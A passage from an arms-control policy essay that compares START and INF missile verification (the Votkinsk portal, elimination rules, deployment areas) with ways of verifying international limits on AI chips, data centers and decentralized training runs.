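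Missile limits had this problem to a much smaller degree, since a missile that counted as ten warheads in 1991 still carried at most ten a decade later. How much it matters for compute depends on the purpose of the limit. If two states only want to stay level with each other, they can tolerate the limit ageing, because both benefit from it. If they want to keep everyone below some dangerous level of ability, they would have to tighten the limit regularly or restrict research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

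### Counting a data center as full

START's rule for empty launchers suggests a way to use electrical capacity despite these defects. An agreement could count every AI data center as if it held as many chips as its power supply could support.

Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s works out at 1.2 kilowatts each, compared with 700 watts for the chip alone, because the rest of the equipment also needs power. At that rate, a site with a 60-megawatt supply counts as 50,000 H100s (60,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.2). It counts as 50,000 even if the owner has installed only 20,000 and can show that some halls are empty. Because the count depends on the power supply, nobody has to go inside to check it.

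The figure of 1.2 kilowatts describes a chip from 2022. If efficiency improves 1.6 times a year, then after two years the same 60 megawatts would support 50,000 × 1.6² = 128,000 H100-equivalents, and the rule would count a full site at less than half its real capacity. START avoided this kind of undercount by counting each missile of a new type as carrying the most warheads that type had carried in tests. A compute agreement could likewise base the conversion from power to H100-equivalents on the most efficient chip a state is known to use anywhere, and apply it to all that state's sites.

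Owners of older chips would object that this made their sites look far larger than they were. Bombers raised a similar problem under START. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as if it had them unless it was visibly different from those that did. A data center could likewise count as full of the best chips unless its owner let inspectors confirm that it held fewer chips, older ones or none. A government could still keep a building closed to inspectors, but doing so would use up more of its allowance.

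Negotiators would also have to decide when a new site starts to count. A missile silo counted once workers had poured the concrete or 12 months after they began digging, whichever came first. This kept either side from claiming indefinitely that a silo was unfinished. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centers go from bare ground to operation in less than two years, so a similar deadline for data centers would have to be short.

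The rule works only for sites that the verifier knows about, and it ties the count to buildings that an attacker could find, which a count of chips need not do. For compute that its owner wants to disperse for protection, performance-weighted chips are therefore the better main unit, even though the parties would argue over the weights. Electrical capacity is better used as a check on the large, visible sites.

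### Spare chips

Suppose the owner of the 60-megawatt site also keeps 30,000 chips in a warehouse. Under a rule that counted only installed chips, the site would count as 20,000, and the owner could raise the actual number to 50,000 by filling the empty racks. The chips in the warehouse correspond to START's spare missiles, and the empty racks to its spare launchers. If the rule instead counts the site as full, installing the chips uses no additional allowance, and the remaining danger is that the owner will move them to an undeclared site.

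An agreement that limited data centers but ignored chips in storage would let a state build up a reserve for a breakout without breaking any rule. Ford found the same gap in New START. To close it, negotiators could count stored chips toward the main limit or give them a separate limit, as START did for mobile missiles. Some allowance for spares is reasonable because chips fail and owners have to replace them. The allowance should be based on how often chips fail, and the spares should be kept in a few declared stores where inspectors can count them.

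Speed matters less when installing spare chips than when reloading missiles. A crew reloads a launcher after firing its missile, and in a nuclear war it matters whether that takes three hours or two days. Chips aren't used up in the same way, so spares mostly add capacity or replace losses. Installing 30,000 of them would take far longer than four hours, but training runs can last for months, so a delay of a few weeks might not matter. A limit on the number of spares would therefore achieve more than a ban on installing them quickly.

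States would also have a good reason to keep spares in case of an attack, since an owner who had lost a building could install them elsewhere. But a rival would find it hard to tell this reserve from preparation for a breakout.

### Training across separate sites

Whether small sites need to be counted at all depends on how well they can work together. In ordinary training the chips exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters in this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

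Researchers have got around this by making the sites communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps, *H*. It then sends the others only the overall change. With *M* sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/*M*) × [(θ₀ − θ₁) + (θ₀ − θ₂) + … + (θ₀ − θ_M)],

where θ₀ is the shared model from which they all started and θ₁ to θ_M are their separate versions after *H* steps. The sites use Δ to update the shared model, and all begin again from the result. If *H* is 30, they communicate one-thirtieth as often, and they can compress what they send.

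*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over ordinary internet links that anyone could join. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model of 72 billion parameters. Each worked alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) went further and removed the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a site that fails or falls behind doesn't hold up the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of this method across four regions of the United States.

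| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Internet | Chips training about 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Chips training about 94.5% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Matched single-site training on standard tests |

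Besides losing time to waiting, a model trained this way might learn less from each operation. The evidence so far suggests the loss is small. In Google's controlled comparison, a model of 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests when eight separate groups of chips trained it, and 70.1 with ordinary training. Google also mixed two types of chip that ran at different speeds and found no clear loss. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. But Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is far from matching the best models of 2026.

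These runs were also small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and about a tenth of their estimate for gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

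Much larger training runs can also be divided, but into large pieces. Google trained its early Gemini models in several data centers joined by its own fast network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a run using 10 gigawatts could be split among 23 sites, averaging more than 400 megawatts each, on a fiber network 4,800 kilometers long. Satellites could find sites of that size, so a verifier could still count them. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) examines whether Europe could combine its scattered data centers in the same way.

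The difficult case for a verifier is a frontier training run spread over many small sites, and there is no public example of one. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to keep track of who is training the most advanced models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and separate sites can generate the attempts without constantly exchanging data.

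A state that meant to cheat would have some advantages over these volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for training at several places under one coordinator and "decentralised" for training in which many parties contribute. Lidin and colleagues had to score every contribution to exclude bad or dishonest work. A government doing distributed training at its own sites could skip the scoring and buy faster connections, but it would have difficulty keeping so many sites secret, and this would be its main problem.

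### When small sites should count together

Scher and Thiergart compare splitting a training run among small sites to "structuring" in finance, where someone divides a large sum into deposits too small for the bank to report. Banks respond by adding up related deposits, and a compute agreement would need to count related sites together in the same way.

Control is a better test of which sites belong together than distance or connection speed. All the sites that one government or company owns or directs should count as one, however far apart they are, unless inspectors have physically restricted the connections between them. Sites that take part in the same training run should also count together, whoever owns them. A rule based on ownership alone would have missed the Covenant-72B training run, to which at least 70 different participants contributed over time. Distance is a poor test because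 those participants needed no particular location. Connection speed is not much better, because their connections were no faster than those in many offices. A rule that exempted slow sites would have to set the speed so low that it exempted almost nobody.

One mobile ICBM can destroy a city on its own, so the question of a minimum size never came up, and START counted every one from the time it left the factory. If the concern is training, by contrast, a small computing site matters mainly for the computing power it adds to other sites. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need two years for a single banned training run, and by then better algorithms would have made the result unimpressive.

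The minimum reportable size should therefore depend more on how many unreported sites a state could run in secret than on what any one of them could do. Suppose a forbidden project needs 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart point out that 20 sites with 5,000 each would provide them, and that a state might accept using 30 percent more chips to divide the run. It would then need 130,000. If sites with up to 5,000 chips went unreported, the state would have to hide 26 of them. With a minimum of 1,000 it would have to hide 130, and with a minimum of 16, more than 8,000. A large country could plausibly hide 26 sites, but hiding 8,000 would involve so many technicians, suppliers and neighbors that somebody would probably talk.

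The advantage of a low threshold shrinks every year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same project would need only about 14,400 chips after two years, which could be spread across about 900 sites of 16 chips each. There is also little room left to lower the threshold. By Nvidia's ratings, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the eight B200s of a typical Covenant-72B participant equal about 18 H100s, just over the draft treaty's threshold of 16. A participant with six would have been below it, and only the draft's separate rule against networking small clusters would have applied.

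*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher threshold, covering only uses of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. It treats the search for large hidden collections of scattered chips as a separate task. This division is reasonable if a violation needs thousands of chips, but the search then has to find sites that are each too small to attract attention.

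The comparison with missiles is much closer if the concern is running models, because a single server can be useful on its own. Scher and Thiergart note that small models already run on laptops, so an agreement covering every machine able to run one would be unworkable. Negotiators could at most limit how many copies of a large model a state could run at once, which again depends on its total number of chips.

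An agreement could also use different minimums for chips and for sites. States would register every AI chip, however few were in one place. They would report locations only for sites above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents, and give a single national figure for the chips at all smaller sites. A rival would then know how many chips were dispersed without receiving a list of the buildings that held them. But the verifier could not check the national figure against specific buildings, so it would depend heavily on knowing how many chips had been made and how many destroyed.

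## Counting production at the factory gate and removals at the end of life

The United States monitored Soviet and later Russian mobile missile production mainly through inspectors stationed outside one factory in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. The inspectors arrived in July 1988 and left on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009).

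### Why the inspectors went to Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 and forbade the Soviet Union to make any more. The plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, the road-mobile ICBM, which the treaty permitted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had physically similar first stages, their canisters were about the same size and weight, and both left the plant in the same sort of railcar. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but a closed canister hid this. The second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25, so the Americans needed a way to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a sealed canister.

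Soviet negotiators proposed that American inspectors use sensors and imaging devices at the factory gate. The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one plant in the other country, around the clock, for up to 13 years, but did not let them go inside. If, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that looked like a banned one, both countries would lose the right to monitor.

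The first American team had 24 members. By September 1988, 23 employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, were running the technical side of the post alongside a small group of military officers. The contractor's staff included engineers, linguists and cooks. Everyone took turns watching the gate. Phyllis Sanders, the site's nurse from 1991, wrote that she did so several times a week in 12-hour shifts.

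### How a missile left the plant

According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the inspectors patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. The plant had one main gate, called the portal, and was allowed at most two other exits, which the Americans had the right to monitor with sensors.

The INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, set the rules for shipments at the portal. Before any shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage arrived, the Soviets had to declare whether it contained a missile or stage of at least that size. Inspectors could then weigh and measure the vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20, it could proceed. If it was big enough but was declared to hold no such missile or stage, the Soviets had to prove that no large container inside held one.

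Inspectors checked a vehicle more closely if it was declared to hold a missile. They measured and weighed the canister from outside and had the right to X-ray it. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside, but the missile stayed in place. Each month, they gave their Soviet escorts a written report that included the number of vehicles declared to contain missiles.

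Eight openings a year sounds like very few, but the inspectors could choose them at random. If *N* missiles leave in a year and *k* of them are banned ones in disguise, the chance that eight random openings will expose at least one is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, 8) / C(*N*, 8),

where C(*N*, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight missiles from *N*. With an invented output of 80 missiles a year, a single disguised missile would have a 10 percent chance of being caught. Ten would have a 67 percent chance. A government that risked one every year for 13 years, during which the Americans could open 104 canisters, would have about a 75 percent chance of getting caught at some point. Sampling is therefore weak against one violation and fairly strong against a program.

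### Three missiles without an X-ray

The Americans planned to scan every missile, rather than rely on a sample, with CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar that would measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) put its cost at between $6 million and $14 million. The machine had not existed when the treaty was signed and took longer to build than expected. Senator Jesse Helms, an opponent of arms agreements, complained that it should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988. Technicians installed the last of the equipment in January 1990.

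American experts then declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviets disagreed. They raised concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets also worried about how the X-rays would affect the solid fuel and which design details the images might reveal. The American site commander replied that the treaty and a detailed agreement signed in December 1989 already entitled him to use the machine.

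On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. Neither side would back down, so they moved it into a heated building in the American compound and watched it together for eight days. Lifflander remembered the Soviet guards putting their rifles on the floor while everyone tossed a foam football around. The factory's managers put its fines for late delivery at $27,000.

On March 9 the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving. The Americans protested, took photographs and asked for the canister to be opened, which the treaty allowed. With flashlights they saw three stages, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. It left without an X-ray, and two more missiles followed the same day after only a manual inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Secretary of State Baker sent an official protest to Moscow. Experts from both governments then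 spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could measure. The machine was working by the end of the month.

The United States called the episode an "ambiguity" and did not allege a violation, which seems right. Every missile that had left Votkinsk in the previous 20 months had also gone without an X-ray, and in June 1989 Baker had told Congress that he was satisfied there had been no violations. The Los Angeles Times also pointed out that the Soviet Union had little apparent reason to hide an SS-20 inside the canister of a more capable missile. CargoScan closed a real gap, though probably nobody had wanted to exploit it.

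### The posts in Utah and Ukraine

The United States made nothing that resembled its own banned missiles, so it had no plant that needed monitoring as Votkinsk did. For reciprocity, it let Soviet inspectors monitor Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The inspectors started work there on July 5, 1988.

Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna factory. The Soviet inspectors stopped any that could hold an object at least 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across, the size of a Pershing II first stage. They measured these vehicles with a tape and a fixed rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists account. At Votkinsk, the Americans took these measurements with infrared scanners and a computer, and they had 28 television cameras to the Soviets' four. Some of the American instruments were so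 complex that they caused delays, and the Los Angeles Times listed technological "overkill" among the lessons of the first year. Magna also had a $1.6 million housing complex for the Soviet inspectors, with a swimming pool and a tennis court.

START provided for three more monitoring posts, but only two opened. In January 1995 Americans began START monitoring at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where the rail-mobile SS-24 had been assembled. The Pavlograd post closed that May by agreement with Ukraine. Russia had the right to monitor a plant in Promontory, Utah, where the MX underwent final assembly, but never set up a post. That right lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production had ended. INF monitoring stopped at both Magna and Votkinsk on May 31, 2001. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, so Russia was then the only country with foreign inspectors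 living outside a missile factory. These dates come from *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the American posts.

### From looking for none to counting them all

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at Votkinsk checked that no SS-20s left the plant. START permitted SS-25s within limits, so its monitors had to count them accurately. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) says the aim was to have some confidence that the other side was not attempting a breakout with missiles designed to be hard to find. The Americans had recorded declared missile shipments in monthly INF reports since 1988, so they had more than six years of figures when START monitoring began.

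The procedure changed with the purpose, as Annex 5 of START's inspection protocol shows (Federation of American Scientists text). At least 30 minutes before a missile reached the portal, an escort announced it and gave its type in writing. The monitors read the serial number on the canister and measured the outside, but they had no right to X-ray or open it.

A canister declared empty got a more thorough check than one declared full. The host had to take off an end cap, remove the contents for viewing, or let the monitors image the inside. The purpose was to count missiles, and a canister declared full already counted as one, so Russia had little to gain by lying about what was in it. But it could have gained an uncounted missile by passing off a full canister as an empty one.

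START also made it harder to move anything out of the factory unobserved. The host had to build a fence around the plant and designate one portal with no more than one rail line. The plant could have no other rail exits, at most two other road exits, and at most four doors for staff, none wider than a meter. The rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, banned open tunnels under the monitored strip around the fence and required warning before a crane went up near it. The monitoring country paid for its own power, heating and construction.

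At plants that made mobile ICBMs with several warheads, monitors could also check up to five times a year that no first-stage motors with nozzles attached were leaving. Without these checks, a country could have shipped the motors out and finished the missiles elsewhere.

### The opening stock

The gate supplies only one of the figures needed for a total. In full, the account is

*M* = *M*₀ + *P* − *D* − *F* − *L*,

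where *M*₀ is the number of missiles declared at the start, *P* is production, *D* is the number destroyed under the treaty's procedures, *F* is the number used up in tests, and *L* covers accidents and missiles put on permanent display. An error in *M*₀ stays in the total forever, however well the inspectors watch the gate.

Much of the opening stock in the INF declarations was non-deployed and therefore out of sight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, the Soviet Union had 826 intermediate-range missiles, of which 356 (about 43 percent) were non-deployed. The United States had 689, of which 260 (about 38 percent) were non-deployed.

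Early in the treaty's life, START gave inspectors about four months to visit declared sites and check the initial figures. Even so, the old stock remained the weakest part of the accounting. Missiles that existed when the treaty was signed needed a serial number only on the canister. Missiles that left the factory later had one on the canister and another on the first stage, and the owner had to report which belonged together. The second system was clearly better because a canister can be reused.

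### Burning, cutting and welding

The INF Treaty required both countries to eliminate all the missiles it covered. By June 1989 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,030 of its 1,846 covered missiles, and the United States 325 of its 846, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Soviets blew some up and launched others. Before a launch, American inspectors confirmed that the missile was of the right type and then watched from a safe distance.

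START's rules for mobile ICBMs were more elaborate. The US government's *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* describes them and gives some of the reasons for them. The owner gave 30 days' notice and took the missile to a declared destruction site. Inspectors read its serial number and measured it to confirm the type. If they still could not confirm it, the owner had to help, for instance by cutting an opening in the canister. The owner did not have to take the missile out, because the Soviets said their solid-fuel missiles were dangerous outside their canisters.

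The inspectors then watched workers burn or explode the stages, or crush and cut up the casings if the fuel had already been removed. The workers also had to destroy the nozzles, the canister, and the front section, which carries the warheads. The owner could take the warheads off months earlier and do as it liked with them, because the treaty counted warheads by counting missiles.

The rules for launchers were different because the Soviets wanted to use the trucks for civilian work. Workers had to destroy the machinery that raised and supported the missile and cut at least 0.78 meters off the chassis. They were not allowed to reattach the pieces. Negotiators added that last rule because the Soviets had welded sections back onto some SS-23 launcher vehicles after eliminating them under the INF Treaty. Rail launchers fell under a stricter rule that required workers to cut them in half.

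A mobile missile or launcher counted against its owner's limit until the elimination procedure was complete, even if the owner had already scrapped it in private. This gave the owner a good reason to invite inspectors and follow the rules. Eliminating a silo did not require inspectors. The owner dug or blasted it out and left the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph it.

### Choosing a stage of chip production

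Making an AI chip takes several factories. A fabrication plant prints processor circuits on a silicon wafer, which is later cut into pieces called dies. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor very fast. A third kind of plant does advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base to make a finished AI chip. Server assembly plants then put the chips on boards with power and cooling.

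Scher and Thiergart think this supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, but some stages are narrower than others. The table shows how narrow each stage was in 2025.

| Stage | What leaves the plant | Main producers in 2025 | Main weakness as a place to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) for most AI chips; Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | The same plants make phone and computer processors |
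| High-bandwidth memory | Memory stacks | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States); CXMT (China) was preparing to start | Some AI chips don't use it |
| Advanced packaging | Finished AI chips | TSMC for most; ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (United States) | Finished chips are small and easy to move |
| Server assembly | Servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (all Taiwan) and many others, with plants in several countries | New plants are easy to open, and chips can bypass them |

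Fabrication plants are attractive places to inspect because they are the hardest to hide and the slowest to build. But their gates would pose the Votkinsk problem on a huge scale, because wafers of AI processors leave in the same sealed carriers as wafers of phone processors. Opening a random sample of carriers would help, since inspectors could easily see the difference between an H100 die, which covers about 800 square millimeters, and a phone processor, which covers about 100. A state could respond by designing AI chips from many small dies, so inspectors would also need to know what each design was for.

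A rack of 72 Nvidia chips leaving a server plant weighs more than a ton, so inspectors using a size threshold like the one at Magna would easily detect it. However, an owner who bought loose chips could assemble the servers in any warehouse, and inspectors at the plant gate would not count them.

Packaging is the closest match to Votkinsk, which was also a final assembly plant, because it turns parts into a working item that can carry a serial number. But chips are much easier to smuggle out. START monitors could ignore a door a meter wide because nobody can walk out with a missile, whereas a worker could carry 20 chips in a bag. Taking out 100,000 chips that way would require 5,000 trips, so one dishonest employee would hardly matter, but 100 workers in a theft organized by the government could finish in 50 shifts. Monitors would therefore have to screen people as well as trucks, as many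 companies with valuable products already do.

Monitors can also check counts from two stages of production against each other. Each H100 contains one processor die and five stacks of HBM. If memory plants deliver 5 million stacks to a packaging plant that makes only H100s, the plant can make at most 1 million chips. If monitors count only 940,000 chips leaving, the other 300,000 stacks must still be in the building, have been scrapped or have been diverted. START's check on rocket motors had a similar purpose. Counting memory is a useful second check because so few companies make it, but it should not be the only one, since a state could switch to AI chips that use ordinary memory.

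Some dies in any batch have defects, and makers often sell partly working ones as cheaper models. A factory could hide production by labeling good chips as rejects, much as Russia could have labeled a full canister as empty. START required the closest checks on items that their owner declared did not count. At a chip plant, this means testing a sample of the rejects and having monitors watch the rest go through a shredder.

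### Factories in other countries

The missile account had no entry for trade. A mobile ICBM built in Votkinsk went to the Soviet forces, so monitors who counted it at the gate knew whose total it belonged to. Most of the AI chips in the United States come from Taiwan. A national account for chips would have to be

chips held = opening stock + made at home + imported − exported − destroyed,

and for many countries imports would be almost the whole of it. The gate in Taiwan would show how many chips existed, but only shipping and sales records would show who had them. Those records can be false. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, obtained processor dies made by TSMC through an intermediary despite American export controls. A monitor at TSMC's gate would have counted those dies correctly and put them in the wrong column.

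Taiwan would also be a difficult place to put the monitors. China claims the island and would object to its signing a treaty as a state, and Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome resident Chinese inspectors. The factory at Pavlograd is a partial precedent, because it ended up in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up, and American monitors worked there with Ukraine's consent. But the United States was not threatening Ukraine. Taiwan could more easily accept monitors from an international body, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, though Beijing would have to trust their figures.

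China's own factories, where SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips, fit the missile model better because they stand on the territory of a state that would be a party to the agreement. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That was an outside estimate, like the uncertain American figures for Soviet mobile missiles in 1989, and monitors at the factory gate would replace it with a count. Whether China would accept them may depend on what it got in return. The Soviet Union got to monitor a plant at Magna that had already stopped making the relevant missile, but China would presumably want monitors at the plants that actually make America's chips.

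Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that would have to take part. This is true for chips already made, but the controls have also given China a strong reason to build up its own supply, and every new Chinese plant is another place where chips would have to be counted.

### What the monitors would learn

Companies guard their production methods closely, and the Votkinsk rules are a possible model for protecting them. The monitors there stayed outside the plant, and monitors at the gate of a chip plant would likewise not need to see the machines inside. CargoScan could view only a slice of each missile, and the Soviets demanded extensive test results before they allowed its use. Under START, the host could inspect the monitors' equipment on arrival and impound anything that seemed able to do more than its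 stated job.

Counting is more of a problem for chips than it was for missiles because it can reveal what share of a plant's output works, a figure that chipmakers try hard to keep from competitors. A monitor who sees 8,000 good chips leave and 2,000 rejects go to the shredder knows that the share is 80 percent. If the monitor's government backs a rival chipmaker, the plant's owner has reason to fear spying. An international body could collect the figures for each plant and give governments only national totals, but governments would then have to rely on its arithmetic.

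Holding one missile for eight days cost the Votkinsk factory a modest fine, but a chip plant that stopped shipping for that long could lose a great deal of business. An agreement should therefore specify what happens when a testing device fails or one side objects to it. At Votkinsk, the right to open a canister served this purpose and kept a dispute about one machine from growing into one about whether the missile was legal.

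### Chips already in use

Scher and Thiergart propose first locating AI chips, either through owners' reports backed by inspections or by monitoring the fabrication plants, and then tracking them. Monitoring the plants works only for chips made after the monitors arrive. By 2025 Nvidia alone had sold several million AI chips to buyers all over the world, and any agreement would have to account for these existing chips.

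This stock is in one respect easier to check than the missiles were. The Soviet state made and owned its missiles and kept the only complete records, whereas a chip's maker is usually a private company outside the buyer's country, with its own records of how many of each model it has sold. If those records show 5 million chips sold into a country whose owners declare 4.75 million, the owners need to account for the other 250,000. Some will have broken or been resold abroad, and proving it years later may be impossible. This check doesn't work for chips that China makes for itself, because the maker and the buyer answer to the same government.

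The missing 250,000 chips become a smaller share of the total only if production continues. If factories add another 5 million comparable chips a year, that share falls from 5 percent to 1.25 percent after three years. It stays near 5 percent if the agreement freezes the number of chips, as the more ambitious proposals would.

Old chips do not become harmless either. If 10 percent of a hidden stock of 100,000 chips fail each year, about 73,000 still work after three years. If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, the remaining chips can do what nearly 2 million could have done at the start. A hidden SS-20 missile would not have become more capable over time. The main drawback of old chips for their owner is electricity use. If the efficiency of new chips improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, the old ones would by then use about four times as much power as new ones for the same work,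 which makes a large hidden site harder to conceal.

Retirement therefore needs the same care as production. Data center owners replace most chips long before they stop working, and a written-off chip could run elsewhere for years. START's rule that an item counts until its destruction is complete would suit chips well, because an owner who wanted to free up allowance for new chips would have to present the old ones to inspectors. The inspectors would match the serial numbers, test a sample to make sure they were real chips and not empty packages, and watch the chips being shredded. The racks and power supplies could be reused, as the Soviet trucks were. Cutting off the chips' connectors would not be enough, since someone could solder on new ones, and the SS-23 launchers showed the risk of leaving owners with parts that can be put back.

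## Setting permitted areas and rules for movement and dispersal

Monitors at a factory gate can count the mobile missiles a country makes, but they can't tell whether a launcher in a later satellite picture is one the country has already declared. START addressed this by assigning every deployed mobile launcher to a small base, and every base for road-mobile launchers to a much larger area around it. Other rules specified when a launcher could leave and what its owner had to report.

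### Small bases inside large areas

Article VI of the *START I Treaty* required both sides to base their deployed road-mobile launchers in restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometers. A restricted area could hold no more than ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. Its garages could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared for that area, so the other side could determine their maximum capacity from satellite images alone.

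Every restricted area had to lie inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Mississippi. Deployment areas could not overlap, and each could contain only one base, which consisted of one or more restricted areas and a maintenance facility. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, neither side planned to put two bases in one area, and banning this was the simplest way to avoid questions about which base a launcher belonged to.

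These boundaries partly solve the two-forest problem. Suppose again that a satellite photographs four launchers in one forest on Monday and four in another forest, 200 kilometers away, on Thursday. If the forests are in different deployment areas and the owner has not announced a relocation or a crisis dispersal, then either the owner has eight launchers or it moved the original four illegally. If both forests are in the same deployment area, which could be more than 350 kilometers across, the photographs still prove only that the owner has at least four launchers.

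The permitted areas gave the owner a lot of room to disperse its launchers. If a base's 40 launchers fill four restricted areas totaling 20 square kilometers, spreading them across the whole 125,000-square-kilometer deployment area gives them 6,250 times as much space. The average density falls from two launchers per square kilometer to one per 3,125 square kilometers. The real gain would be smaller because rivers, towns and soft ground would reduce the usable space.

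START did not limit how many road-mobile launchers could be outside their restricted areas for training, maintenance or testing, as long as they stayed inside the deployment area and returned to the same base. The owner could therefore have legally sent out all 40 launchers at once without notice, even when there was no crisis.

The permitted areas could also change. The *Protocol on Notifications* required an owner to declare a new facility at least 30 days before the first missile or launcher arrived there. The two sides could also redraw existing boundaries through their joint commission, as they did in May 1996 for the road-mobile base at Teykovo (US State Department, *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, 2002).

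### Stricter rules for trains

A missile train can use a country's whole rail network, so the negotiators could not usefully confine it to a deployment area. They relied instead on narrow exits, advance notice and a quota.

Each side could base its trains in no more than seven rail garrisons, which were stretches of track with parking sites. A garrison could have at most five parking sites, so neither side could base more than 35 trains. Each garrison could have only two entrances, with at most two sets of tracks through each, and no point on its track could be more than 20 kilometers from an entrance. Observers therefore had only a few places to watch for departing trains.

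All trains carrying the same type of missile had to have the same arrangement of launchers and supporting railcars while in garrison, which made them easier to identify from above. The owner could rearrange a train while it was out on the rail network, but had to report the change after a routine trip or a relocation. The owner also had to announce how many launchers would leave, and from which garrison, at least 24 hours before any routine departure. No more than half of all rail-mobile launchers could be out on routine trips at once. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that road-mobile launchers needed no such limit because they had to stay in their deployment areas.

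### Where spares could be

START also listed the kinds of sites where each side could keep spare missiles. Apart from sites for submarine missiles, these were maintenance facilities at bases, loading points, factories, repair shops, storage sites, destruction sites, test ranges and space launch sites. A similar list for spare mobile launchers included training sites. The treaty also listed where a side could keep first-stage rocket motors for mobile missiles, so finding a single motor anywhere else would have proved a violation, whatever the total number of missiles.

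A spare could be in transit between listed places for up to 30 days. The owner had to report the trip within 48 hours of its end, giving both places, the dates, the means of transport and, for a mobile missile, the serial number. No advance notice was required, so the other side might not learn that a spare had moved until 32 days after it left.

To prevent quick reloading, the rules required factories, repair shops and storage sites to be at least 100 kilometers from any deployment area for the same type of missile. A truck averaging 25 kilometers an hour would need four hours to cover that distance, and four hours was also the threshold between a legal reload and a banned one. Training sites had to be 100 kilometers from test ranges for a similar reason, since a side could have up to 40 launchers at training sites and several dozen missiles at test ranges.

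Some existing Soviet sites did not meet these rules, so the negotiators wrote exceptions for them. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* describes two storage sites, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, that could be as little as 20 kilometers from a deployment area if they were at least 60 kilometers from any restricted area or maintenance facility. A training site at Plesetsk could stay near the test range but could hold no more than 12 launchers. If the Soviet Union closed any of these three sites under the treaty's procedures, it could not reopen that site.

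### Four ways to leave a base

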